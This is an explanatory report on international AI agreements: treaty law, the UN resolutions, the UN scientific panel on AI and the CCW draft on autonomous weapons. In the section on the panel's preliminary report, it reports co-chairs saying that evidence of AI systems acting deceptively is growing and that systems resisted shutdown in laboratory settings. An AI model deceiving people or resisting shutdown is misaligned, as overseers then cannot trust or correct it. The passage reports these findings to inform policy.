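# International agreements and declarations on AI: what they cover, whether they bind, and how they treat narrow and general systems

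## What makes an international text on AI binding, and what do "narrow" and "general" AI mean?

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are texts in which governments jointly state how they will develop, use or restrain AI systems. Since 2019, states have adopted resolutions on AI at the United Nations (UN), issued declarations at summits, and negotiated one treaty open to countries worldwide, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI. A framework convention sets general duties and leaves the detailed rules to later agreements. Researchers and campaigners have also proposed treaties on systems more capable than any that exist today.

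Most of the international texts on AI that states have adopted are not legally binding. They also use "AI" to mean different things, from the software in a single weapon to a hypothetical machine that outperforms people at nearly everything.

### Treaties

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), concluded in 1969 and in force since 1980, contains most of the law on treaties. The treaty database LegaCarta describes it as a codification of customary law, meaning rules that states already followed because they regarded them as law. Customary rules apply even to states that never joined the Convention.

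Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A pact, a protocol or a charter can therefore be a treaty.

To make a treaty, negotiators usually settle a text, which governments then sign. Signature alone can bind a state if the treaty so provides, but large treaties commonly also require ratification, by which the state tells the others that it accepts the treaty as binding. The time between signature and ratification allows a government to obtain any approval required by its constitution. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, an agreement takes effect for the United States only after the country has met the requirements of domestic and international law and the President has ratified it or formally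 consented in some other way. A state that did not sign can often join later by accession, which has the same effect as ratification.

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it will not join.

A treaty starts to bind its parties on the date it enters into force. The treaty normally sets the condition for this, often a number of ratifications; if it does not, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound. If an AI treaty required ten ratifications and forty governments signed it on the opening day, they would have no obligations under it, apart from the duty in Article 18, until the tenth ratified. It would then bind only the ten that had ratified, and the other thirty would still have only the Article 18 duty.

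From that point, the parties must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use their domestic law to justify failing to do so. The treaty creates no obligations for other states without their consent (Article 34). A treaty on advanced AI would therefore not bind the United States and China, where the leading developers are, unless they joined it.

A state can also join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that removes or changes the effect of certain provisions for that state. The treaty may forbid reservations, and no state may make one that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Reservations are reciprocal. If a country reserved the right not to report accidents involving military AI, the parties that accepted this would not have to report theirs to that country either.

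### Resolutions and political declarations

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly cannot make laws that bind them. Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter allow it to discuss almost anything and "make recommendations". Its decisions do have legal effect inside the UN, where it approves the budget (Article 17) and can set up subsidiary bodies (Article 22). The Assembly can therefore create and fund a panel on AI, but it cannot order a member state to regulate an AI laboratory.

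The UN Security Council can bind member states, which agree in Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. In response to a threat to peace, it may impose measures such as cutting off trade or communications. Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and the concurrence of the five permanent members (Article 27), so the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each block a binding decision on AI.

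A political declaration is a text in which governments state aims or make promises without accepting a legal duty. US federal regulations exclude documents with only political or moral weight from the category of "international agreements", giving the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, as an example. Governments choose such texts largely for their flexibility, which the United States named as a principal benefit in *Non-Legally Binding Exchanges and Instruments*, a submission to the UN's legal experts. Governments may still have strong moral and political incentives to comply with non-binding texts, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *International Law and Agreements*.

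It is not always easy to tell a declaration from a treaty, and the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is still working out how to do it. In June, Fife (2026) presented five draft conclusions on behalf of the Commission's drafting committee in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. Whether a text is binding depends on the participants' common intention. A clause stating that the text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show that they did not intend to be bound, though other provisions may contradict it, such as one setting up a procedure for legal disputes. The title is weak evidence, since a "memorandum of understanding" can be a treaty.

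A text's status is harder to determine when it doesn't say whether it binds. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, used the working rule that significant agreements between states bind unless the parties indicate otherwise. According to Fife, some members of the Commission opposed drawing that inference from a missing clause. A few texts are only partly binding. Santalova, in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, reports one member's example of the Yaoundé Code of Conduct, which is expressly non-binding except for one provision on mutual assistance.

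### Obligation, precision and delegation

Whether a text binds is only part of what a reader needs to know about it. Abbott and colleagues proposed three scales, on each of which a text can score high or low more or less independently of the others:

- **Obligation** is the degree to which a commitment binds in law. The scale runs from an unconditional duty down through duties with escape clauses and exhortations ("shall endeavour to") to an explicit statement that no legal duty exists.
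- **Precision** is how clearly the rule specifies the conduct it requires. At the bottom of the scale nobody can determine whether a state has complied.
- **Delegation** is the authority that states hand to a third party to interpret the rules, apply them or settle disputes. A court with binding powers scores high, and bargaining among the governments themselves scores lowest.

An invented clause on testing AI models shows how the scales work. In a weak version, the participants at a summit "recognise the importance of testing advanced AI and encourage appropriate testing". This wording creates no duty, doesn't define "appropriate", and appoints no body to interpret it. In a strong version, which is high on all three scales, each party to a treaty "shall prevent the release of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations until the Agency has tested it against the list in Annex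 A", and a tribunal issues binding rulings on disputes.

Whether a text is binding doesn't determine how precise its commitments are. A treaty could provide that each party "shall endeavour to promote appropriate testing, taking account of national circumstances". That would be binding law, but a government could publish a leaflet and claim to have complied. A declaration could disclaim any legal effect yet promise that, from a fixed date, each participant will publish the Annex A results for every model above 10²⁶ operations at least thirty days before release. No court could enforce that promise, but a journalist could easily check whether the results were published on time.

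| The invented clause | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | A real arrangement of this type, in the classification of Abbott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague words in a declaration | Low | Low | Low | Group of 7 |
| Exact words in a treaty, with an agency and a tribunal | High | High | High | World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property |
| Vague words in a treaty | High in form, weak in wording | Low | Low | Vienna ozone convention (1985) |
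| Exact words in a declaration | Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act (1975) |

A vague treaty may still be worth having, because states can add precise and binding rules later, as they did with the Montreal Protocol two years after the ozone convention. Declarations can also lead to binding law, since repeated promises shape what states expect of one another and may in time produce customary law or a treaty. Abbott and colleagues took no position on whether agreements generally strengthen over time, and they gave two counter-examples. The legal strength of the whaling rules stayed roughly constant, and that of the exchange-rate system declined.

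A rule can be precise without being strict. An order to "drive slowly" may slow a cautious driver more than a limit of 55 miles per hour, and an AI rule with an exact threshold applies to no one if the threshold is too high. Vague wording matters less where a court or agency can clarify it over time, as the European courts did with competition law. Most international rules have no such body, so each government interprets its own duties.

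Abbott and colleagues also deliberately left compliance out of their definition, so a text can score high on every scale even if governments break it.

### Narrow, general-purpose and frontier AI

Narrow AI is designed for one task or a small set of tasks. For example, the chess program Stockfish beats every human player but cannot write a letter. A general-purpose AI model, which is a legal category in the European Union's AI Act, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. One example is GPT-4, which the US company OpenAI released in 2023. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Bubeck and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could solve unfamiliar problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law.

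Narrow and general AI systems differ in the range of tasks they can do, but that range is a poor measure of how dangerous they are. A narrow system can guide a weapon, while a small general-purpose model may do many tasks badly.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023, and its GPT-6 Astra, which began to reach customers in September 2026, is one now. A rule for "frontier AI" that didn't define the term further would cover different models each year.

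### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a system that matches or surpasses humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Today's leading models are clearly general in the range of tasks they handle. Whether any of them is AGI depends on how well a system must perform, on which tasks, and compared with whom, and researchers have not agreed on these criteria.

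The term "AGI" became popular without a way to measure it. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg proposed it in 2001 as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that a writer named Gubrud had already used it. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind suggested defining levels of AGI by both capability and generality. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives a more concrete definition, an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the score, using versions of the tests that psychologists use on people. The equal weights keep an excellent result in mathematics from hiding a near-absence of another ability. The models of 2025 fell short on this measure because they were narrower than educated people overall, though far better at some tasks. Newer models have since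 replaced them, so this finding will go out of date sooner than the definition.

According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data without giving the system any general ability to reason. If he is right, a high score on familiar material is weak evidence of general ability, and a test of AGI needs problems the system has not seen before.

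ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that humans can solve in full, is an attempt at such a test. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs it, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 per cent when run with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used features designed by OpenAI. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The outlet Expansión (2026) reported in *AGI has arrived* that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of such claims, disputed in September that Astra qualified.

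Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists. In *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), AGI need not know or do everything, and superintelligence is the name for a hypothetical level beyond it. Stockfish does not qualify because it is superhuman only at chess. The US government has recently used "super intelligence" in a different sense, as a new name for AI, so a document with those words in its title may deal entirely with systems already on sale.

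### Four ways to single out systems

Anyone drafting an agreement must decide which systems it covers, and there are four basic ways to do so.

A rule can be defined **by use**, so that it covers what people do with a system. A ban on certain autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human action once activated, would apply whether the software was narrow or general. This approach suits harms that occur in a recognisable setting. It works less well for a model with thousands of possible uses, because the developer finishes training it before most of those uses exist.

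A rule based on generality covers any model that can perform a wide range of tasks, so it can apply before anyone has chosen a use for the model. It also covers weak models that pose little risk, and drafters must still decide how wide the range of tasks has to be.

A rule based on **capability** applies once a system can do some specified thing, such as guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. A ban on superintelligence would be one such rule. Capability comes closest to what people fear, but somebody has to test for it, and the result can depend heavily on the test. Astra's two scores came from the same model, so a treaty with a pass mark of 80 per cent would have had to specify the surrounding software too, or let a third party choose it.

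**By training compute.** The rule applies to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For a standard language model, engineers estimate the total as about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold in the invented clause. Doubling the data raises the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above it. A developer can calculate this before training starts, so the rule is precise. But compute is only an indirect measure of ability. Better methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations, so a threshold that nobody revises will gradually miss the models its drafters meant to cover.

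A treaty could combine these approaches by presuming that every model above a compute threshold is covered, letting developers rebut that presumption with capability tests, and authorising an agency to move the threshold as training methods improve.

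## What have UN resolutions on civilian AI covered?

The UN General Assembly's resolutions on civilian AI define their scope by use. They apply to non-military AI, whether the system sorts X-rays or answers questions on any topic, and they set no threshold of capability or compute. They mostly concern economic development and access to the technology, and none requires member states to regulate AI.

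Until August 2025, the General Assembly adopted its main texts on civilian AI without a vote because no state objected strongly enough to ask for one. Member states have voted twice in 2026 and were divided in the second vote.

| Date | Decision | Led by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Resolution 78/265, on safe AI for development | United States | No vote |
| July 2024 | Resolution 78/311, on capacity-building | China | No vote |
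| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Sweden and Zambia, as facilitators | No vote |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | Spain and Costa Rica, as facilitators | No vote |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | UN Secretary-General, who proposed the list | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions |
| November 2026 | Draft on supporting the panel and the Dialogue (committee stage only) | Russia | 79 for, 57 against, 42 abstentions |

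### UNESCO's Recommendation of 2021

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, produced the first global text. Its General Conference adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. All 193 members approved it, but the United States was not among them because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. Members must report to UNESCO on what they have done about a recommendation, but they are not required to comply with it.

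The Recommendation sets out values and principles, such as fairness and human oversight, and applies them to policy areas including education, health, work and the environment. Its strictest provision is that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. It does not fix a single definition of AI, because any definition would have to change with the technology, and it sets no special rules for the most capable systems.

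The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) took note of the Recommendation and of two tools that UNESCO had built on it, one to assess a country's readiness for AI and the other to assess a system's ethical impact.

### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The United States proposed that Assembly text, resolution 78/265. The draft circulated on 11 March 2024 listed 55 sponsors. By the time the Assembly adopted it ten days later, 123 countries, including China, had signed on, according to *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*, an Associated Press report in Asharq Al-Awsat. The American representative said her country had worked with more than 120 others on the wording, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial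 Intelligence towards Global Good*.

The fifth of the resolution's thirteen numbered paragraphs is the strongest. In it, the Assembly calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to people's rights. No one is responsible for deciding which systems those are.

Paragraph 6 is the longest. It contains seventeen measures for governments to promote, among them:

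- testing systems for risks before deployment;
- letting users and outsiders report flaws, misuse and incidents;
- watermarks or labels that identify AI-generated content;
- human review, explanation and redress where automated decisions affect people;
- training data in more languages;
- research into the effects on jobs.

Governments are to take these measures "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities, so a government that took none could argue that they did not suit its circumstances.

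In paragraph 4 the Assembly asks states to help developing countries with funding, infrastructure, data and computing resources. It also asks for technology transfers "on mutually agreed terms", a standard UN phrase that leaves the technology's owner free to refuse. The remaining paragraphs cover data governance, competition, the private sector and the UN's own agencies.

The resolution created no institution, set aside no money, and gave states no deadlines or reporting requirements. It would score low on obligation, precision and delegation. But it covered safety fairly broadly, and proposals for stricter agreements also contain several of the measures in paragraph 6 (pre-deployment testing, incident reports, labelling).

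China followed with resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024, again without a vote. The draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), listed China and 27 co-sponsors, mostly developing countries. Only four of those (Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia) had also been on the American text's first list of sponsors.

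Its narrower subject is capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use and develop AI. In paragraph 5 the Assembly encourages richer states in particular to provide training, technical assistance, joint laboratories and AI centres, and to share technology, again on mutually agreed terms. It asks governments to weigh both the benefits and the risks of open-source AI, and it supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in development cooperation. The only task with a deadline was given to the Secretary-General, who was to report on developing countries' difficulties within two years and "within existing resources".

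China's July resolution reaffirms the American one from March and borrows much of its language, with small changes of emphasis. In March the Assembly recognised a need for collaboration to promote a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", and in July it called on the international community to provide one. China can cite that wording against US restrictions on its access to advanced chips. The July text omits the March resolution's measures on testing, incident reporting and labelling.

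The Associated Press took the two adoptions as a sign that the United States and China were cooperating on the first international steps on AI. They were, but neither resolution required either government to change anything that it or its companies were doing.

### Why military AI is left out and development comes first

Both 2024 resolutions explicitly exclude military AI. The US-led resolution limits its key term, "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, to the non-military domain. The China-led resolution "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes.

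The way the Assembly divides its work partly explains this. Its First Committee handles disarmament and security, and its Second Committee handles economic questions. Both resolutions came up under an agenda item on the follow-up to UN conferences "in the economic, social and related fields". Military AI went through the First Committee, which approved a separate text by 165 votes to 2 in the autumn of 2024, with Russia and North Korea against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

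Excluding military AI also makes agreement easier. A government can promise to promote trustworthy AI in hospitals without opening its weapons programmes to discussion. The resolution had 123 co-sponsors, and that many would have been hard to find if it had covered those programmes.

The resolutions emphasize development because developing countries have most of the votes. Their bloc, the Group of 77, which negotiates together with China, contains well over half of the UN's members. Few of these countries have companies that build leading models, so most are chiefly concerned with whether they will get to use the technology and have a say in its rules. The Sustainable Development Goals of 2015 also supplied wording on development that all members had already accepted. The United States presented its resolution largely in terms of development, with examples such as earlier diagnosis of disease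 and better prediction of floods.

A drawback of limiting the resolutions to civilian AI is that they cover only some uses of a general-purpose model. The same model can draft a school timetable and help to plan an air strike, and the resolutions apply only to the timetable. It isn't clear whether training and testing such a model count as civilian or military.

### The Global Digital Compact

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider political document. Most of the Compact deals with matters other than AI, such as internet access, online safety and data. In its last objective, on AI governance, states committed to creating a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue within the UN. They also asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary funding of AI capacity-building.

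The Compact does not set a size, budget or procedure for either body, and it contains no rules for developers of advanced models. The Pact covers military AI separately, in its chapter on peace and security.

The Assembly approved the Pact by consensus, but only after voting not to consider a late Russian amendment against UN interference in states' domestic affairs.

### How the panel and the Dialogue work

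Settling the details took almost another year. In August 2025, the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus as proof that the UN was still relevant. But Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, warned that the group's "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations did not mean it had given up its priorities, above all capacity-building, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

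The Secretary-General proposes the panel's 40 members, and the Assembly appoints them. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their governments. Each year they must publish a report that draws together existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel does not run experiments on AI models, and because the Assembly created it, it cannot compel companies to hand over information.

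The panel also does not recommend policies. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. According to the United Nations transcript of their July 2026 briefing, reporters repeatedly asked them what governments should do, including whether an international body should examine new models before release. Each time, they declined to answer for the panel. Bengio explained that evidence and preferences are different things, and that mixing them distorts the evidence. He gave the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where politicians wrangled over the summary of the science. Ressa added that Washington and Beijing can both use a report without prescriptions.

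A reporter from the news agency AFP drew the opposite lesson from the IPCC. She said that thirty years ago it had also concentrated on describing the science, that this hadn't worked, and that many of its experts had since begun telling governments what to do. Bengio answered that the UN had given the political task to the Dialogue, and that the scientists were still free to argue for policies on their own account. This answers the objection only if the Dialogue can produce policy. Its mandate is to hold policy discussions and build consensus among governments, with companies, researchers and civil society also taking part, but it cannot adopt binding rules.

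### The vote on the panel's members

The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The United States had asked for a recorded vote, and its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

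Only Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the expert's links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a large state-owned bank. Britain voted for the list of members and asked them to publish their working rules, including how they would use evidence and handle disagreements. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" for the panel.

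The United States was almost alone in this position, which reversed its earlier one. Two years before, it had written the General Assembly resolution that affirmed the UN's role in building a global consensus on AI.

### The preliminary report

The panel released its first assessment on 1 July 2026, after about six weeks of writing. Ressa said the text contains only what all forty members, from 37 countries, could accept, and called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Requiring everyone's agreement would tend to remove the most alarming claims as well as the weakest, which makes the remaining findings harder to dismiss as the view of one side.

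Ressa summed them up under pace, power and control. On pace, the panel cited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI. The top score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in sixteen months. The panel's figures stop in May 2026, so they understate what current models can do.

The United States holds 75 per cent of the computing capacity in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, China 15 per cent and all other countries together 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 of the notable models of 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and those in other countries 13. Private companies built 91 per cent of these models.

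Bengio said that no known technique guarantees that an AI system will follow instructions, norms or laws, and that evidence of systems acting deceptively was growing. Ressa said that systems had also resisted shutdown in laboratory settings. Developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain levels of risk, but each company defines those levels itself, without a standard test or an outside check. The panel counted more than 40 instruments for governing AI and found them fragmented, with most of the activity inside companies.

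The panel could not draw confident conclusions about AI's effects on employment or the wider economy. It also could not compare the energy and water use of different systems, because companies don't report them in a common way. Bengio stressed that nobody knows whether progress will level off or speed up as AI does more of the work of AI research. Governments therefore face what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma", in which proof of a danger may arrive too late to act on it.

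In places, the panel's evidence seems close to advice. According to Ressa, its firmest directional claim is that the most urgent shift in governance is from policing individual pieces of content to regulating the systems that spread and tailor them, which a legislator would have trouble telling apart from a recommendation.

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had no such restriction. He said the lesson for governments was "Do not wait" in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

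### Geneva, July 2026

Governments met for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Its clearest result was broad attendance. According to the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung, Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a debate on AI. Their attendance matters because including every country is the process's main claim to legitimacy, but it does not show that they agreed on anything.

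In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported on the AI for Good summit, held in the same city that week. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told the audience that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for communications technology, thought binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the present political climate. Anja Kaspersen of the engineering association IEEE thought a treaty before the second Dialogue, in 2027, would be "difficult".

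A new body did emerge that week, the AI for Good Global Commission, a group of more than 40 heads of state, UN officials and company executives. Its mandate is to widen access to AI, but it cannot make rules. The American and Chinese governments are not part of it, and civil society groups protested at being left out.

An ITU technical standard for benchmarking foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) has existed since March 2025. At the summit, a group of institutions began turning it into a shared testing system, with a Chinese state-backed academy leading the work. Such standards are voluntary, but Stokel-Walker notes that whoever writes the benchmarks strongly influences what counts as safe.

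### Bridgetown

Guterres called for more ambitious measures on 23 November 2026, at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados co-hosted. He asked member states to develop within a year "a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management", with independent oversight, Arab News reported. Under his proposal, independent experts would assess advanced models, and governments would report serious incidents across borders.

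This goes beyond the Assembly's resolutions, which encourage testing and incident reporting but leave both to each government. It still falls well short of a world regulator. According to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), Guterres said in his speech that he was not proposing a one-size-fits-all model, and he spoke of comparable assessments, common terms and shared lessons from incidents.

The summit's closing statement is a political appeal by the hosts, not a treaty, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a pledge from Washington or Beijing. Guterres also proposed a fund for AI capacity-building with a target of about 3 billion dollars in initial commitments, but the statement names no donors. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to win support for both.

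Small states had their own reasons to attend. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and that a government buying an AI system should be able to switch it off. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the scientific panel, reported that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, so a system that passes its safety tests in English may not be safe in those languages. Military AI was off the agenda here too, although Guterres repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

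### The Russian draft

A day after the summit, the Assembly's Second Committee, in which every member state has a seat, approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Brazil, China and India voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), a Russian report based on the state agency TASS.

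Russian outlets report 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release, reports 47. EconoTimes also dates the vote to 25 November, but Russia's UN mission dates it to the 24th, and Russian reports of the vote appeared before midnight that day in New York.

Much of the draft's reported content is familiar. Its title offers support for the panel and the Dialogue, and the draft too excludes military uses. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* quotes a clause saying that human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems, which matches paragraph 5 of the American resolution almost word for word. More contentiously, the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing countries. *Russia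 Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites a Russian diplomat who said that Western resistance was most evident over technology sharing and development aid.

Western delegations objected for different reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to steer a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussion had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. Russia replied that its draft did not duplicate any other work.

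The 57 votes against the draft are therefore poor evidence that 57 governments oppose UN involvement in AI. Canada, Norway and Switzerland had joined the European Union's statement welcoming the panel in February, but in November they voted against the draft, which offered to support the panel. They objected to this particular text, and the United States is the only opponent on record as rejecting the panel and the Dialogue outright. Some states that did not oppose the draft also had reservations. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the two bodies, and Zambia abstained because no one had secured the money for poorer countries to take a real part in the second Dialogue.

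Even so, the change since 2024 is large. The American resolution attracted 123 co-sponsors, while the Russian draft had five sponsors in all. In February, 98 per cent of the states that voted yes or no supported the panel's members. In November the figure was 58 per cent. Governments already disagreed in 2024 about who should share technology and on what terms, but phrases like "mutually agreed terms" obscured the disagreement. They are now less willing to accept such phrases.

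The draft approved by the committee still had to be adopted by the full Assembly, which was due to consider it in December. Resolutions there normally need a simple majority of those voting yes or no, so the draft would pass if countries voted as they did in committee. The Assembly would then have adopted a resolution on AI governance despite opposition from the country that produced more than half of the notable AI models of 2025.

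## What have states agreed about military AI?

States have not concluded a treaty on military AI. They have come closest on autonomous weapons. In September 2026, the 128 parties to a UN weapons convention agreed on the elements of possible rules but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The General Assembly has also passed several resolutions on military AI, and groups of governments have issued declarations outside the UN. The American and Chinese presidents have agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons.

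International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war, already applies to all military AI systems. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions when they attack. Governments disagree about whether AI also needs its own rules.

### How autonomous weapons came to the CCW

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its separate protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had deployed them, and campaigners hoped for an equally early ban on autonomous weapons. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on these weapons, and a coalition of civil society groups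 launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. That November the CCW's parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons.

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations and is open to every party to the convention.

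In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. The central ones were that IHL applies fully to these weapons, that people remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that states should check whether a new weapon is lawful before adopting it. Others covered the danger of terrorists acquiring the technology and safeguards in its design. Two more were that states should not describe the technology in human terms or hamper its peaceful uses. None of the principles banned a weapon or required states that already accepted IHL to give anything up.

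Two years later the group could not agree on any conclusions. Its members had proposed options ranging from a treaty to no further legal measures. In 2023 the parties postponed that argument by having the group draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let delegations work on the content of the rules without first settling whether they would be legally binding. The group then met formally for thirty days over three years.

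### Which weapons the description covers

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening.

This description covers what the machine does, regardless of how it does it. The draft never uses the phrase "artificial intelligence", and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that some autonomous weapons use no AI. A warship gun that detects incoming missiles by radar and fires without waiting for an order would fit the description even if its electronics dated from the 1980s. A large language model that read intelligence reports and proposed targets would not fit it, however capable, as long as officers chose what to strike and launched the attack themselves.

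The draft also closes some loopholes. A system still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets, or if someone uses it only to injure people or destroy objects. The second provision deals with a decade-long dispute over the word "lethal". China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on keeping the word, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The word remains in the draft, but it now excludes very little.

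The group changed some of this wording before adopting its final text in September 2026. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said for the record that members understood the new description to depend on what a system can do. The group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. On this reading, a government could not exclude an armed drone from the description by calling it a surveillance aircraft.

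The chair also distinguished between specific targets that people choose and targets that they specify only by type. A weapon sent after a particular tank column that planners have identified may fall outside the description, but one set to attack any tank it finds in a valley falls within it, because the machine selects which tanks to hit.

A weapon can meet the description and still be legal. The prohibitions come later in the text and cover far fewer systems, which is why France and several other delegations wanted a broad description.

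### What the draft would prohibit and what it would regulate

Switzerland called the structure a "two-tier approach" that prohibits some systems and regulates the others. In the December draft, the prohibited tier consists of weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot be used in compliance with IHL. The draft also prohibits using an autonomous weapon to attack civilians, or when its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited".

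Armies may use the remaining autonomous weapons under "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft lists what states should do to ensure this, including:

- limiting the types of target, the length and area of the operation, and the number of attacks the weapon can make on its own;
- preventing the system from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, for example by learning as it operates;
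- making sure that someone can switch the weapon off in time, or that it disables itself;
- testing it in realistic simulations and training its operators.

The same weapon can be acceptable in one operation and prohibited in another. If an army releases a munition over open sea for half an hour to hunt enemy warships, its commander can predict fairly well what it will hit. If the army releases the same munition over a city for a day to attack anything shaped like a military lorry, nobody can predict what it will hit, and the second prohibition would probably apply.

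Most of the prohibitions restate existing law, which forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. The newer material is in the regulated tier, which mostly uses "should".

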